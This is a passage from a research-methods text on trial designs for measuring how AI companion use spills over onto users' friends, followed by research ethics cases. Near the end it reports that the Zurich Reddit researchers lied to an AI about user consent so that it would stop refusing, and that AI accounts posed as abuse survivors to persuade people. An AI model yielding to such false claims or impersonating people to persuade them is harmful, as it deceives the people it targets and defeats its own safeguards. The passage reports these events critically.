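Loneliness = region's usual level + national level at that survey + β × (1 if the restriction is in force, 0 if not) + pupil characteristics + error

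Here β is the average effect of the restriction on all pupils, including those who never used a companion. The researchers should also run the regression with use of any chatbot for company as the outcome. If pupils lied about their age or moved to another app, use would hardly fall, and a β near zero would not be evidence that companions have no effect.

If use did fall, the restriction could serve as an instrument. Suppose it reduced the share of pupils using companions by 10 percentage points and average loneliness by 0.02 SD. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.2 SD for each pupil who stopped. But this isn't the effect on that pupil alone, because Ben's restriction can also affect Ana. It is the combined effect on Ben and everyone around him. (It would still include any grief, and any effect of using a companion less without stopping.)

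To estimate the spillover separately, the researchers could run the main regression only on pupils who had said before the announcement that they had never used a companion. They would have to follow the same pupils over time, because anyone who stopped due to the restriction would look like a non-user afterwards. They could also compare 18-year-olds at the same schools, who keep their own access while many of their friends lose it, with 18-year-olds in the other 20 regions. The 18-year-olds at the same schools would be a poor comparison group for 17-year-olds. If the restriction affected both ages through their friendships, subtracting one group's results from the other's would remove part of the effect.

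The study should include a placebo outcome, something that the restriction shouldn't change, such as how many pupils have asthma. If asthma also appeared to fall in the restricted regions, the mix of pupils answering the survey had probably changed. The study should also test a placebo date, using only surveys from before the announcement and pretending that the restriction had begun a year early. An apparent effect on loneliness would suggest that the regions were already diverging.

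These checks wouldn't detect another policy that began on the same day. A region that restricts companions may also ban phones in schools, and the regression would attribute the effects of both to the companion rule. To separate them, the researchers would need some regions that adopted one policy without the other. They would also need to analyze the weeks between announcement and enforcement separately, because some pupils would stop early and others might use their companions more while they could.

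If the restriction changed average loneliness by 0.02 SD, the survey would need roughly 80,000 pupils in each of the four groups (restricted and unrestricted regions, before and after) to have an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming different pupils answer each time. Following the same pupils would reduce that number, but events that affect every school in a region at once, such as a teachers' strike or a flood, would increase it.

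Running the survey for several years would help separate grief from the lasting effects of being without a companion. Pupils who lost a companion when the restriction began might be lonelier that autumn because they missed it. Most children who were eight or nine at the time would have had no companion to lose. When they reached secondary school, the researchers could compare them with children of the same age in regions where companions were still available.

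## Randomised trials that include friends and non-users

Researchers can test whether one person's use of an AI companion affects a friend by randomly assigning who uses one and then measuring the friend's wellbeing. The companion and chatbot trials described earlier all assigned individuals and measured only those individuals' wellbeing. The best models for a trial that also covers friends and non-users are trials of health education, cash grants and social media.

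### Assigning whole groups together

In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly assign groups instead of individuals. For example, they might survey every pupil in 80 school year groups, apply the treatment to a randomly chosen half of the year groups, and survey everyone again at the end. Each pupil's final score reflects both their own treatment and their friends', so the difference in scores between the treated and untreated year groups is the total effect.

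A trial in Bradford, England, is using this design to test limits on social media. According to its registration, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), the researchers plan to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 from 30 to 36 year groups in 10 to 12 schools. In half of the year groups, an app will limit social media to an hour a day and block it between 9pm and 7am for six weeks. In the other half, the same app will only record screen time. The main outcome is anxiety, and the trial is due to finish in May 2027.

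Digital Watch's *UK study tests social media restrictions on children's mental health* explains that the researchers assign entire year groups to capture social effects among friends. If only Ana lost Instagram at 9pm, she might lie awake wondering what her friends were saying, but she would have less to miss if they all lost it too.

A cluster trial can't show how much of the total effect comes from a pupil's own limit and how much from friends' limits. But researchers can get part of the answer from pupils who never used the product. If a trial stopped all companion use in some year groups, and pupils there who had never used a companion became less lonely than those in other year groups, the difference would have to be a spillover. The Bradford trial isn't set up for this because it requires everyone to have a smartphone, and few teenagers with one avoid social media entirely. Teenagers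 who don't use companions are much easier to find.

The choice of which apps to restrict also matters. The Bradford app does not restrict messaging services such as WhatsApp, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. A trial of AI companions that blocked Character.AI but not ChatGPT would miss most AI companionship.

### Varying the share of people treated

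A two-stage trial can separate a treatment's effect on the people who get it from its effect on others in their group. Researchers first randomly assign each group a saturation, the share of its members who will get the treatment, and then randomly choose which members get it. Statisticians usually assume partial interference, meaning that people can affect others in their own group but nobody outside it.

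The table applies this to the invented town from earlier, where a companion raises its user's wellbeing by 0.10 SD and lowers the wellbeing of each of the user's five friends by 0.03 SD. It assumes that everyone who gets a companion uses it and that all friendships are within the group.

| Saturation | People given a companion | People not given one | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
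| 20% | +0.07 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| 60% | +0.01 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

Within each group, people with a companion are 0.10 SD better off than those without one, which is the direct effect. People without a companion do worse as saturation rises, which is the spillover effect. The last column gives the total effect. Without groups at 0%, researchers would have to guess the level of wellbeing when nobody has a companion.

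One large example is the Honduran trial that Christakis cited in defence of his earlier research. Airoldi and Christakis (2024) describe it in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*. Their team mapped friendships among 24,702 people in 176 villages by asking whom they spent free time with, whom they talked to about private matters, and who their close friends were. The team then randomly set the share of households in each village that would get monthly visits about the health of mothers and babies for 22 months: 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Afterwards, a separate team that didn't know who had received the visits surveyed people in every village, whether or not they had been visited.

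In villages where every household was due to get visits, 50.7% of people knew that babies should have only breast milk for six months, compared with 29.5% in villages where no household was, a total effect of 21 percentage points. Airoldi and Christakis found a direct effect on 33 of their 117 outcomes and a spillover effect on 18. Chance alone would produce about six significant results in 117 tests at the usual threshold, so some effects probably did spread. But the outcomes were health knowledge, attitudes and practices, and knowledge spread more easily than practices did. A neighbour can pass on a fact about breastfeeding in one conversation, so the trial is a better guide to measuring spillovers than to whether moods spread.

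Adding saturation levels involves a trade-off. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2018) show in *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference* that designs that are better at detecting spillovers are worse at detecting the average effect of treatment. Eight levels suited a trial with 176 villages, but a trial with 40 schools would do better with two or three.

### When the lottery itself hurts

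Trials of cash grants have measured wellbeing among people who got nothing, and the results depend on how the researchers chose the recipients. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers in Kenya*, Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues (2018) studied a charity that gave about $1,000 to poor households in 328 of 653 villages. In those villages, every household with a thatched roof got the money, about a third of the total, and no others did. About ten months after the last payment, recipients' wellbeing was 0.09 SD higher than that of similar households in the other villages. Their ineligible neighbours gained 0.11 SD.

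Counting only the recipients' gains would put the average rise in these villages at 0.03 SD, when it was about 0.10 SD. The neighbours probably gained because the recipients spent their money locally. A later analysis by Egger, Haushofer and colleagues found large economic benefits for households that got no cash.

The trial can't show how much of the recipients' 0.09 SD gain came from their own cash. Every eligible household in a village got the money, so the gain also includes any benefit from living near other recipients.

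An earlier trial of the same charity's grants chose recipients by lottery among the poor households in each village, and its results were less favourable. The more money a village received, the more life satisfaction fell among eligible households that missed out, and the estimated harm to them was larger than the benefit to recipients. The economist Berk Özler discusses these results in the World Bank's *The unbearable subjectiveness of wellbeing*. He and colleagues had seen something similar in Malawi, where girls who lived near recipients but got nothing themselves became more distressed, although recipients' siblings felt better.

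*Spillover Effects of Transfer Programs* pools several experiments and also finds that random exclusion within a village harmed people's psychological wellbeing, especially in the poorest households, while exclusion under an eligibility rule did not. The evidence conflicts on timing. Özler reports that the effects in Kenya and Malawi mostly faded, but the pooled analysis finds that the harm emerges in the longer term. In *Cash Transfers and Social Preferences of Children*, Haushofer, Larreboure and colleagues also found some evidence of lower wellbeing among recipients' neighbours three years after a lottery.

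This is a serious problem for a two-stage companion trial. If half of a class won a free subscription and the other half became unhappier, the cause might be envy of the winners rather than less time with them. Researchers could reduce the envy by giving the others something of equal value, such as a subscription to a music app. They could also adapt Özler's suggestion of varying the eligibility rule between places. For example, they could ask only daily users to stop using companions in some schools, daily and weekly users in others, and everyone in the rest. Saturation would then vary without a lottery within schools, although the people who stopped would no longer be a random sample of users.

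### Surveying one person's friends

Researchers can also measure spillovers without recruiting whole schools. They can ask companion users to name their five closest friends, then survey those friends. After the survey, they randomly assign each user to stop using their companion for six weeks or carry on. At the end, they compare the friends of people who stopped with the friends of people who didn't. Because the assignment is random, homophily can't explain a difference.

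The result is the effect on Ana of one friend stopping while everyone else carries on. Multiplying it by the number of users would not give the total effect if a second or third friend's use matters less than the first's. Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, show how to test for this. In a marketing experiment for a mobile data product, they randomly exposed people to either one or two friends who had been encouraged to share a coupon. A companion trial could similarly recruit two of Ana's friends and randomly ask neither, one or both to stop.

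The people Ben names won't be typical non-users. On average, people's friends have more friends than they do, a fact that Airoldi and Christakis used to find well-connected villagers. Someone with many friends probably suffers less when one of them is busy, so the design is likely to miss the isolated people who have most to lose. Researchers should also contact the friends directly. If Ben has to pass on the survey, he may be more likely to do so when he has given something up for the study, and the friends surveyed would then differ between the trial's two groups.

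Adding friends to an existing trial would be cheap but usually not enough to detect effects on them. If Zhao and colleagues had surveyed three friends of each of their 625 participants, and friends of the same person were slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1), they would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.14 SD on friends. That is larger than the 0.10 SD effect on the participants themselves.

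### Stopping alone or together

Deactivation experiments normally ask scattered individuals to stop using a platform while their friends continue. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election, and paid about a quarter of them to leave the platform for six weeks and the rest to leave for one. The longer break improved a combined score for happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram, though the Instagram result was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

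Allcott and colleagues warn that the effects could differ if many people stopped at the same time. The difference between their 0.060 SD and the 0.085 SD that Braghieri and colleagues found when Facebook reached whole colleges may not be due to spillovers, because the studies are 15 years apart and measured different outcomes in different people, and Facebook changed greatly in between.

Bursztyn and colleagues asked students directly about stopping alone and stopping together. In Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the sample included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users at American colleges. The researchers went through three steps with each user:

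1. They found the lowest payment the student would accept to leave the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram.
2. They asked the same question on the assumption that they had also asked all the other participating students at the college to leave for money. The averages fell to $39 and $37.
3. They asked what the student would accept, or pay, to have all the participants leave, including the student. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 and Instagram users $6.

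Many students were therefore using a product they would have paid to get rid of. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and it can exist only if other people's use makes life worse for those who don't join in. Their definitions imply the size of that harm. If users value a world with TikTok $24 less than one without it, and they still want $55 to leave on their own, then being off TikTok while everyone else is on it must be about $79 worse for them than a world without it.

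When the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, the students wanted to keep the apps even when giving them up meant everyone else would lose them too. The TikTok result therefore isn't just a product of the questions or of a general dislike of technology.

These figures are prices, and nobody measured how students felt after a shared break. The break would have gone ahead only if the researchers had recruited two thirds of a college's students, but their recruitment panel included, on average, just 7% of a college's undergraduates. Students put the chance of the break happening at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely valued Instagram even less. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to take part in a deactivation study.

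Companions are less likely to create this kind of trap because a private conversation gives others little to miss out on, but they could create a different one. If Ana's friends become harder to reach in the evenings because they are talking to chatbots, she may start using one too, even if the whole group would rather go back to talking to each other.

A trial could recruit groups of five friends who all use companions. Nobody would stop using them in some groups, one randomly chosen member would stop in others, and everyone would stop in the rest. Suppose loneliness fell by 0.05 SD among people who stopped alone and by 0.15 SD among people who stopped together. The extra 0.10 SD could come from having friends who had also stopped using companions, or from the shared project of giving something up, which could bring friends closer whatever they gave up. To separate these effects, the comparison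 groups should give up something else together, such as a mobile game.

Friendship groups overlap, so one person may belong to a group that stops using chatbots and another that doesn't. Friends who all agree to stop are probably closer, or more worried about their chatbots, than most groups of friends.

### How many people a trial needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups of unconnected people, at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers need this many people in each:

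n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

For 0.10 SD, n is about 1,570. But pupils in the same year group share teachers, friends and events, so each extra pupil adds less information than an unconnected person would. If *m* is the number of pupils in a year group and ρ is the correlation between them, researchers have to multiply n by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With year groups of 150 and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 149 × 0.02 = 3.98. The trial therefore needs about 6,250 pupils, or 42 year groups, in each arm. Ogburn gives a formula for any pattern of connections, and defines the effective sample size as the number of unconnected people who would provide the same information.

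| Difference to detect | Unconnected people per arm | Year groups per arm | Pupils per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 42 | 6,300 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 167 | 25,000 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | about 460 | 69,000 |

A trial to detect a spillover of 0.03 SD would need nearly 140,000 pupils in total, about four times as many people as Allcott and colleagues' two experiments combined. If researchers measured the spillover only among non-users, and each year group had 100 of them, they would need about 520 year groups per arm.

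The correlation of 0.02 is an assumption, and the number of year groups needed is sensitive to it. Detecting a difference of 0.10 SD would require about 26 year groups per arm if the correlation were 0.01, and about 88 if it were 0.05. Researchers should therefore estimate the correlation from existing school surveys before they set the size of a trial.

Adding year groups increases statistical power much more than adding pupils to each group. Surveying 50 pupils in each of 62 year groups is about as informative as surveying all 150 in each of 42, and takes half as many questionnaires. With a correlation of 0.02, a trial with fewer than 31 year groups per arm could not reliably detect an effect of 0.10 SD, however many pupils were in each group.

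The cheapest improvement is to survey pupils before the trial starts. If pupils' and year groups' earlier scores explain half of the variation in their later ones, adjusting for them halves every number in the table. On the same assumptions, the Bradford trial could detect a difference of about 0.16 SD without this adjustment and about 0.11 SD with it. The adjusted trial could find a moderate effect on anxiety but not a small spillover.

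### What to ask, and whom

Researchers should measure loneliness and life satisfaction with standard scales and ask everyone the same questions. Non-users have less reason to answer a survey about chatbots, so researchers should present it as a survey about friendship and daily life, pay non-users the same as users, and follow up just as persistently when they don't reply.

Daily prompts are the best way to measure mood, because one evening's mood is a poor guide to how someone usually feels. If a person's moods on different days have a correlation of 0.3, the average of seven daily reports has 60% less variance between people than a single report does, so a trial using the average needs 60% fewer people. A random subset of pupils could answer prompts for one week before the trial and one week near its end, which would burden them less than months of notifications.

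To detect displacement, researchers should ask both Ana and Ben how many hours they spent together. If Ben knows he is in a study of whether giving up a chatbot makes people more sociable, he may exaggerate the hours. Ana has less reason to, especially if she doesn't know what Ben was asked to do. If his reported hours go up and hers don't, the change is probably in his reporting. Researchers should also ask Ana how much time she spends with people in total, and whether she would like to give her friends more or less support.

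Researchers need to map friendships before anyone knows their assignment, because the treatment can change who is friends with whom. Papamichalis, Forastiere and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks*, report that this happened in Honduras. If an AI companion led a user and a friend to drift apart, a map drawn afterwards would leave out that friend, who may be the person most affected. Researchers can still draw a second map at the end to measure changes in friendships as an outcome.

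### Leaks, dropouts and half-hearted users

However a cluster trial groups pupils, some will have friends in other groups. If one in five of a pupil's friends is in another year group, and each friend's use has the same effect, a trial that assigns whole year groups will miss a fifth of the spillover. The Bradford researchers assign year groups within the same school, which stops differences between schools from distorting the results but makes spillover between year groups more likely. For a trial that is mainly about spillovers, it is worth paying for more schools and treating only one year group in each.

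Contamination is a separate problem, in which people don't stick to their assignment. Pupils asked to stop using a companion may carry on in secret, and pupils in the comparison group may start using one because a cousin recommends it. Researchers should still compare everyone by their original assignment. Regrouping pupils by what they did would undo the randomisation, because those who didn't stick to their assignment may be the loneliest.

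A trial that introduces companions can encourage people to use them but can't force anyone to confide in a chatbot. Most people given Replika in Guingrich and Graziano's trial didn't want to use it for long. If encouragement raises use by 30 percentage points, an effect of 0.10 SD on each new user changes the group's average by only 0.03 SD, before any spillovers. The trial then needs about 460 year groups per arm instead of 42. As with the regional restrictions, dividing the change in the average by 0.3 wouldn't isolate the effect on users, because that change would include any spillovers.

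Trials that ask existing users to stop partly avoid this problem, because those people already have the habit. But Allcott and colleagues found that people who left Facebook spent most of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on them. Ben might likewise give up his companion and watch videos instead, leaving Ana no better off.

Even modest dropout can create a bias larger than the spillover effect. Suppose 5% of the pupils in one arm stop answering, all of them 1 SD lonelier than average, and nobody drops out of the other arm. The first arm will then look 0.05 SD less lonely than it is. Surveying pupils during lessons would help, as would paying both arms equally, which Zhao and colleagues did not do.

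Researchers also can't hide a chatbot ban from the pupils in a school-wide trial, but they can make the comparison group's experience as similar as possible. Allcott and colleagues did this by giving their comparison group a one-week break, and the Bradford app does it by recording screen time without limiting it. Using separate teams for treatment and surveys, as in Honduras, also prevents interviewers from hinting at the answers they hope for.

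The hardest problem is running a trial for long enough, because friendships may take months to recover or fade. Researchers in the Honduran trial kept a treatment going for nearly two years, but those villagers were receiving help, whereas users would have to keep giving up their AI companions. A trial lasting a school year is probably near the limit. Researchers will have to use natural experiments to study effects that build up over a childhood.

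### A specimen trial

Suppose researchers recruit 180 secondary schools and study one year group of about 150 pupils aged 16 and 17 in each. A third of the pupils, about 50 per school, use AI for company, emotional support or romance. In September everyone completes a survey and names up to ten friends. The researchers then randomly divide the schools into three arms of 60:

- In the comparison schools, users give up companion chat for one day.
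- In the half-stop schools, a random half of the users give it up from October until June, and the other half for one day.
- In the full-stop schools, all users give it up from October until June.

Pupils can still use chatbots for homework. An app blocks dedicated companion apps, and pupils who use general assistants agree not to discuss personal matters with them. Everyone gets the same payment for each survey, and all users get the same bonus whether they stop for a day or for the year.

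The main comparison is between non-users in the full-stop and comparison schools, and the main outcome is their loneliness in June. The researchers estimate the effect of a pupil's own break by comparing users in the half-stop schools who were assigned to take a break with those who were not. They estimate the total effect of stopping by comparing the averages for all pupils in the full-stop and comparison schools.

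| Feature of the trial | Error it avoids |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of schools | Mistaking similar friends or shared surroundings for influence, as the Framingham analyses may have done |
| Up to ten named friends per pupil | Missing most friendships, as the Framingham contact sheets did |
| Friendships mapped in September | Leaving out friends who drift apart because of the treatment |
| Non-users identified in September | Counting people who have just stopped as people who never started |
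| Surveys of all pupils, with equal payment | Measuring only users, as companion trials have done |
| Loneliness scales and daily prompts | Treating emotion words as feelings, as in the Facebook experiment |
| Hours together reported by both friends | Relying on the person who knows what the researchers expect |
| One year group per school | Leakage between year groups |
| A one-day break and equal bonus for comparison users | Unequal dropout, and envy of people who win a lottery |
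| Records of other app use | Mistaking a switch to another chatbot for a real break |
| Surveys in November, March and June, and a year later | Mistaking early grief for a lasting effect |
| Analysis that allows for similarity within schools | Confidence intervals that are too narrow |
| One main outcome, published in advance | Picking the most striking of many results |

With 27,000 pupils, this trial would be six times the size of Bradford's. If pupils' September survey scores account for half of the variation in their later scores, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.06 SD in non-users' loneliness. Dropping the half-stop schools and dividing all 180 schools between the other two arms would lower the detectable change to about 0.05 SD, but the researchers could no longer separate the effect of a pupil's own break from the effect of friends' breaks.

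A non-user with five friends would have one or two who use companions. If 60% of users stopped, each non-user would have an average of one friend who stopped, and the trial could detect an effect of 0.06 SD per friend. Detecting 0.03 SD per friend would require nearly 800 schools. If the smaller trial estimated a difference of zero, its interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.04 SD. That would rule out large average spillovers from a year's break, but not small ones that could still outweigh the effect on users.

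## Consent and oversight, from the Facebook experiment to companion studies

When Kramer and colleagues published the Facebook experiment in June 2014, many people were angry that the company had tried to change users' emotions without asking them. No independent committee had judged whether the experiment should go ahead, and even some of its defenders thought one should have. Researchers who study AI companions can easily ask users for permission. The harder problem is that a trial can also affect users' friends, who never agreed to take part.

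### A data policy in place of consent

Kramer and colleagues dealt with consent in one sentence, writing that the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy because software had counted the words without any researcher seeing the text. They described users' acceptance of this policy when they joined as "constituting informed consent for this research", but the version in force in January 2012 didn't contain the word "research". They also treated consent as a matter of privacy, whereas many users objected to Facebook changing their feeds, a complaint that applies whether or not anyone read their posts.

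American universities have institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that decide whether research on people is ethical. Kramer worked at Facebook, and Hancock and Guillory were at Cornell University. According to Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, the researchers said Cornell's board had found that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment "for internal purposes". Cornell confirmed this.

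The law professor James Grimmelmann (2014), in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, collected accounts of the study that are hard to reconcile. The Facebook paper credits all three researchers with designing the study. Cornell described Hancock and Guillory's role before the analysis as "initial discussions" and said they never had access to users' data. Susan Fiske, who handled the paper for the journal, told a reporter that the researchers had reported approval from their university's board, which regarded the data as a pre-existing dataset. But a board that decides a project is outside its remit hasn't judged whether the project is ethical.

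The journal required both a board's approval and a statement that participants had given informed consent. In July 2014 Verma published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a problem without retracting the paper. He defended the decision to publish, given what the researchers had told the editors, but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

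Kramer had already responded on his Facebook page. *Facebook researcher apologizes for toying with users' emotions* (Lorenzetti, 2014) quotes him as "very sorry" about how the paper had presented the research and about the anxiety that followed. He did not apologise for running the experiment without asking people, though he said its benefits might not have justified the anxiety. A longer extract in FutureFive Australia includes the line "our goal was never to upset anyone".

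### Why the Common Rule did not bind Facebook

The Common Rule, the main American policy on research involving people, normally requires approval from a review board and informed consent. Informed consent means telling people the purpose of the study, what will happen to them and what the risks are, and letting them refuse. A board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm people's rights or welfare. Researchers should explain the study to participants afterwards where appropriate.

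The rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or pay for, and institutions can promise to apply it more widely. Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm* explains that Facebook didn't have to comply because it was a private company with no federal research funding. Cornell had promised to apply the rule to all its research on people, whoever paid for it.

Cornell's position therefore depended on whether it was "engaged" in the research. The federal Office for Human Research Protections does not require every institution working on a project to review it, according to its *Guidance on Engagement of Institutions in Human Subjects Research*. In general, a university is engaged if its staff intervene in people's lives for the study or obtain identifiable private information about them. It is not engaged if its staff only help write the paper. Helping to design a manipulation that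 a company then carries out falls between these cases.

Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, uses the term "IRB laundering" for the danger that a regulated institution can avoid both review and informed consent by leaving enough of the work to an unregulated one. The same could easily happen with companion studies. A university team could suggest that a chatbot company make its product colder for a random half of users and give the team anonymous results to analyse.

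A board that had reviewed the Facebook experiment might have waived consent. The risk was arguably minimal, but it's harder to argue that asking was impracticable, because websites routinely get people's agreement with one click. If 1% of Facebook's 1.3 billion users had agreed to occasional experiments on their feeds, the company would have had 13 million volunteers, about 19 times as many people as it used. Facebook would not have had to tell them which week an experiment was running. Volunteers may react differently from other users, though, so the results would have applied less clearly to everyone else.

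### The arguments for and against

The critics' main argument has four steps:

1. Changing what people see in order to study their reactions is research on people.
2. Such research needs informed consent, unless an independent board finds good reason to waive it.
3. Accepting a website's general policy is not informed consent, because it doesn't describe the experiment or let people refuse.
4. No independent board considered a waiver.

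If these are all true, the experiment was wrong even if it harmed nobody. Scientific American's *Did Facebook's Mood Experiment Violate Research Ethics?* adds that people can reasonably consider it a harm in itself to be experimented on without consent. It also notes that a study can be unethical without being nearly as bad as the most notorious medical experiments.

Critics also pointed out that Facebook didn't tell participants afterwards that they had been in the experiment, that some of them may have been minors, as Facebook acknowledged, and that the researchers described no attempt to exclude people who were depressed or otherwise vulnerable. The average effect was about one word in a thousand, but some people could have been affected much more. If the filter had seriously harmed one participant in 100,000, or about seven people in all, counting emotion words would not have revealed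 it.

Defenders mostly dispute the second step. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2015) argues that companies constantly introduce new products and practices without knowing their effects, and that the responsible thing is to keep testing them. She calls it an "A/B illusion" to be more suspicious of a company that randomly gives people one of two versions than of one that gives everybody the same version without testing it.

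This is a strong argument when both versions are acceptable. If Facebook could legitimately have shown everyone fewer positive posts, it is hard to see why showing fewer to some people and measuring the result would be worse. But a company might want to make such a change only to find out whether it upsets people. Kramer said Facebook was worried that friends' good news made users feel left out, and that friends' negativity might drive them away, so a filter on either kind of post could conceivably have become part of the product. The paper didn't clearly explain those motives.

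Yarkoni (2014) also considers purpose important. In *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, he argues that the researchers did nothing ethically questionable if Facebook designed the experiment for its own reasons and only later decided to publish. The Facebook paper states that all three researchers designed the study, which counts against that version of events, though it doesn't show who had the idea. It would also be odd if the ethics of changing someone's feed depended entirely on whether an academic got involved before or after the change.

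Another defence is that criticism will make companies more secretive. Meyer and several other ethicists argued this in *Nature* in July 2014, with the support of about 30 colleagues. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed consent in social media research* (2014) accepts that the study did not meet the requirements for informed consent, but notes that experiments for profit receive less scrutiny than published ones. Private experiments are probably riskier, and the public learns less from them. This is a good reason to scrutinise them more, but a weak reason to scrutinise published experiments less. It is also hard to test whether the criticism reduced publication, because nobody outside the companies can count their unpublished studies.

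The two sides agreed more than the public argument suggested. Carnegie Mellon University's *Facebook Study Did Not Breach Research Ethics* (2014) gives the views of Alex John London, a philosopher who co-wrote the *Nature* article. He thought users could reasonably expect Facebook to alter their feeds, so explicit consent wasn't necessary. But he thought it would have been better to get consent, and that Facebook should have asked a review board to look at the study.

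Facebook announced a new internal review process in October 2014. A commentary from the Petrie-Flom Center (2014) asked whether the reviewers had any training in research ethics and whether researchers could appeal. It also warned that review boards sometimes approve bad studies and sometimes block important ones.

### What people objected to

*Using Ethical-Response Surveys to Identify Sources of Disapproval and Concern* (Schechter and Bravo-Lillo, 2014) reports a survey of 3,539 American online workers, conducted in the week after the story broke. The survey asked about short descriptions of five experiments. One was based on Facebook's, and the researchers randomly varied its details. The table covers the 2,102 people who had not heard of the real experiment.

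| Experiment described | Should not proceed | Would not want someone they cared about included |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook hides positive or negative posts | 24% | 35% |
| Facebook hides only positive posts | 31% | 39% |
| Facebook adds extra positive posts | 14% | 20% |
| Twitter hides positive or negative posts | 16% | 27% |
| Facebook hides posts and promises not to use the results for advertising | 32% | 42% |
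| University researchers send students fake emails to obtain passwords | 29% | 45% |

Adding only positive posts was the one change to the Facebook description that made a statistically significant difference after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. A university board had approved the real study behind the password experiment, which suggests that board approval doesn't guarantee public approval.

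People who already knew about the Facebook experiment were much more critical, and 46% of those who read the original description thought it should not proceed. News coverage may have influenced them, or they may have known that Facebook hadn't asked for consent, which the descriptions left out. Because of that omission, the survey is more useful for comparing experiments than for estimating how many people would object to a real one.

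Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, analysed 2,790 comments on 20 news articles about the experiment. Some commenters were shocked that Facebook ran experiments at all, and others hadn't known that it selected the posts in their feeds. Some thought that anyone who trusted Facebook was a fool, and others saw nothing wrong. Few commenters weighed the possible benefits of the research. People who comment on news articles aren't a representative sample, so the analysis can identify objections but can't show how common they are.

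One commenter raised the problem of spillovers. If Facebook hid a friend's news and this damaged the friendship, then "more people than just the research subject were manipulated". Hallinan and colleagues recommend treating people who don't use a platform as having a stake in research on it. They also suggest that asking people to opt in could resolve some of the main concerns, even if researchers don't reveal the details of the design.

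*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments that tested Meyer's earlier idea of an A/B illusion. In one, people read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent infections. They rated the appropriateness of printing a safety checklist on doctors' badges at 3.9 out of 5 and of displaying it on a poster at 4.4, but rated randomly assigning patients to one or the other at only 2.7. Across four of the team's experiments, 18% of people who read about a randomised test complained about missing consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone.

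Other researchers doubt that people dislike experiments in general. Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* describes research by Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn, who found that people sometimes don't mind hidden experiments and that their reactions are highly predictable. People judged an experiment about as harshly as the least acceptable thing it did to anyone. Mazar and colleagues concluded that aversion to experiments was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that Mazar's team reproduced the effect when they repeated an original study exactly, and stopped finding it only after they changed the scenarios.

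Companion researchers can most safely conclude that people care about what an experiment does as well as whether researchers ask permission. Taking away something people value will probably provoke more objections than offering them something extra. Unfortunately, the best way to study established habits is a trial in which researchers ask existing users to stop.

### AI-written arguments on Reddit

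The same issues arose again when researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) places the experiment between November 2024 and March 2025. The AI accounts posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Their personas included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

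The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. iAfrica reports that the researchers falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent, presumably to stop it from refusing. The article also cites draft results in which the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

Unlike the Facebook experiment, the Reddit experiment went to a university ethics committee. A university spokeswoman confirmed that the committee had reviewed the wider project, which included the experiment and three other studies (Ho, 2025). The committee warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*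 (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval, although it had warned the lead researcher.

Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. That decision denies them a reward for breaking the forum's rules, but it also means people were deceived for a study whose full methods and results other researchers can't check.

The secrecy had a scientific purpose, because people who know they are arguing with a machine may respond differently. But the researchers could have recruited volunteers who agreed that some of their opponents might be AI. OpenAI had already tested how persuasive its models were on existing posts from the same forum, without posting any replies there. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist interviewed by Horizons, says that research participants provide a service and should be told about the risks, even small ones.

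### Friends who never enrolled

Suppose Ben agrees to give up his AI companion for a study. Ana may see more of him, or she may have to comfort him every night. Under American rules, Ana isn't normally a research subject if the researchers measure only Ben, even though the study affects her. She usually becomes one if they record identifiable private information about her, such as Ben's view that she is depressed.

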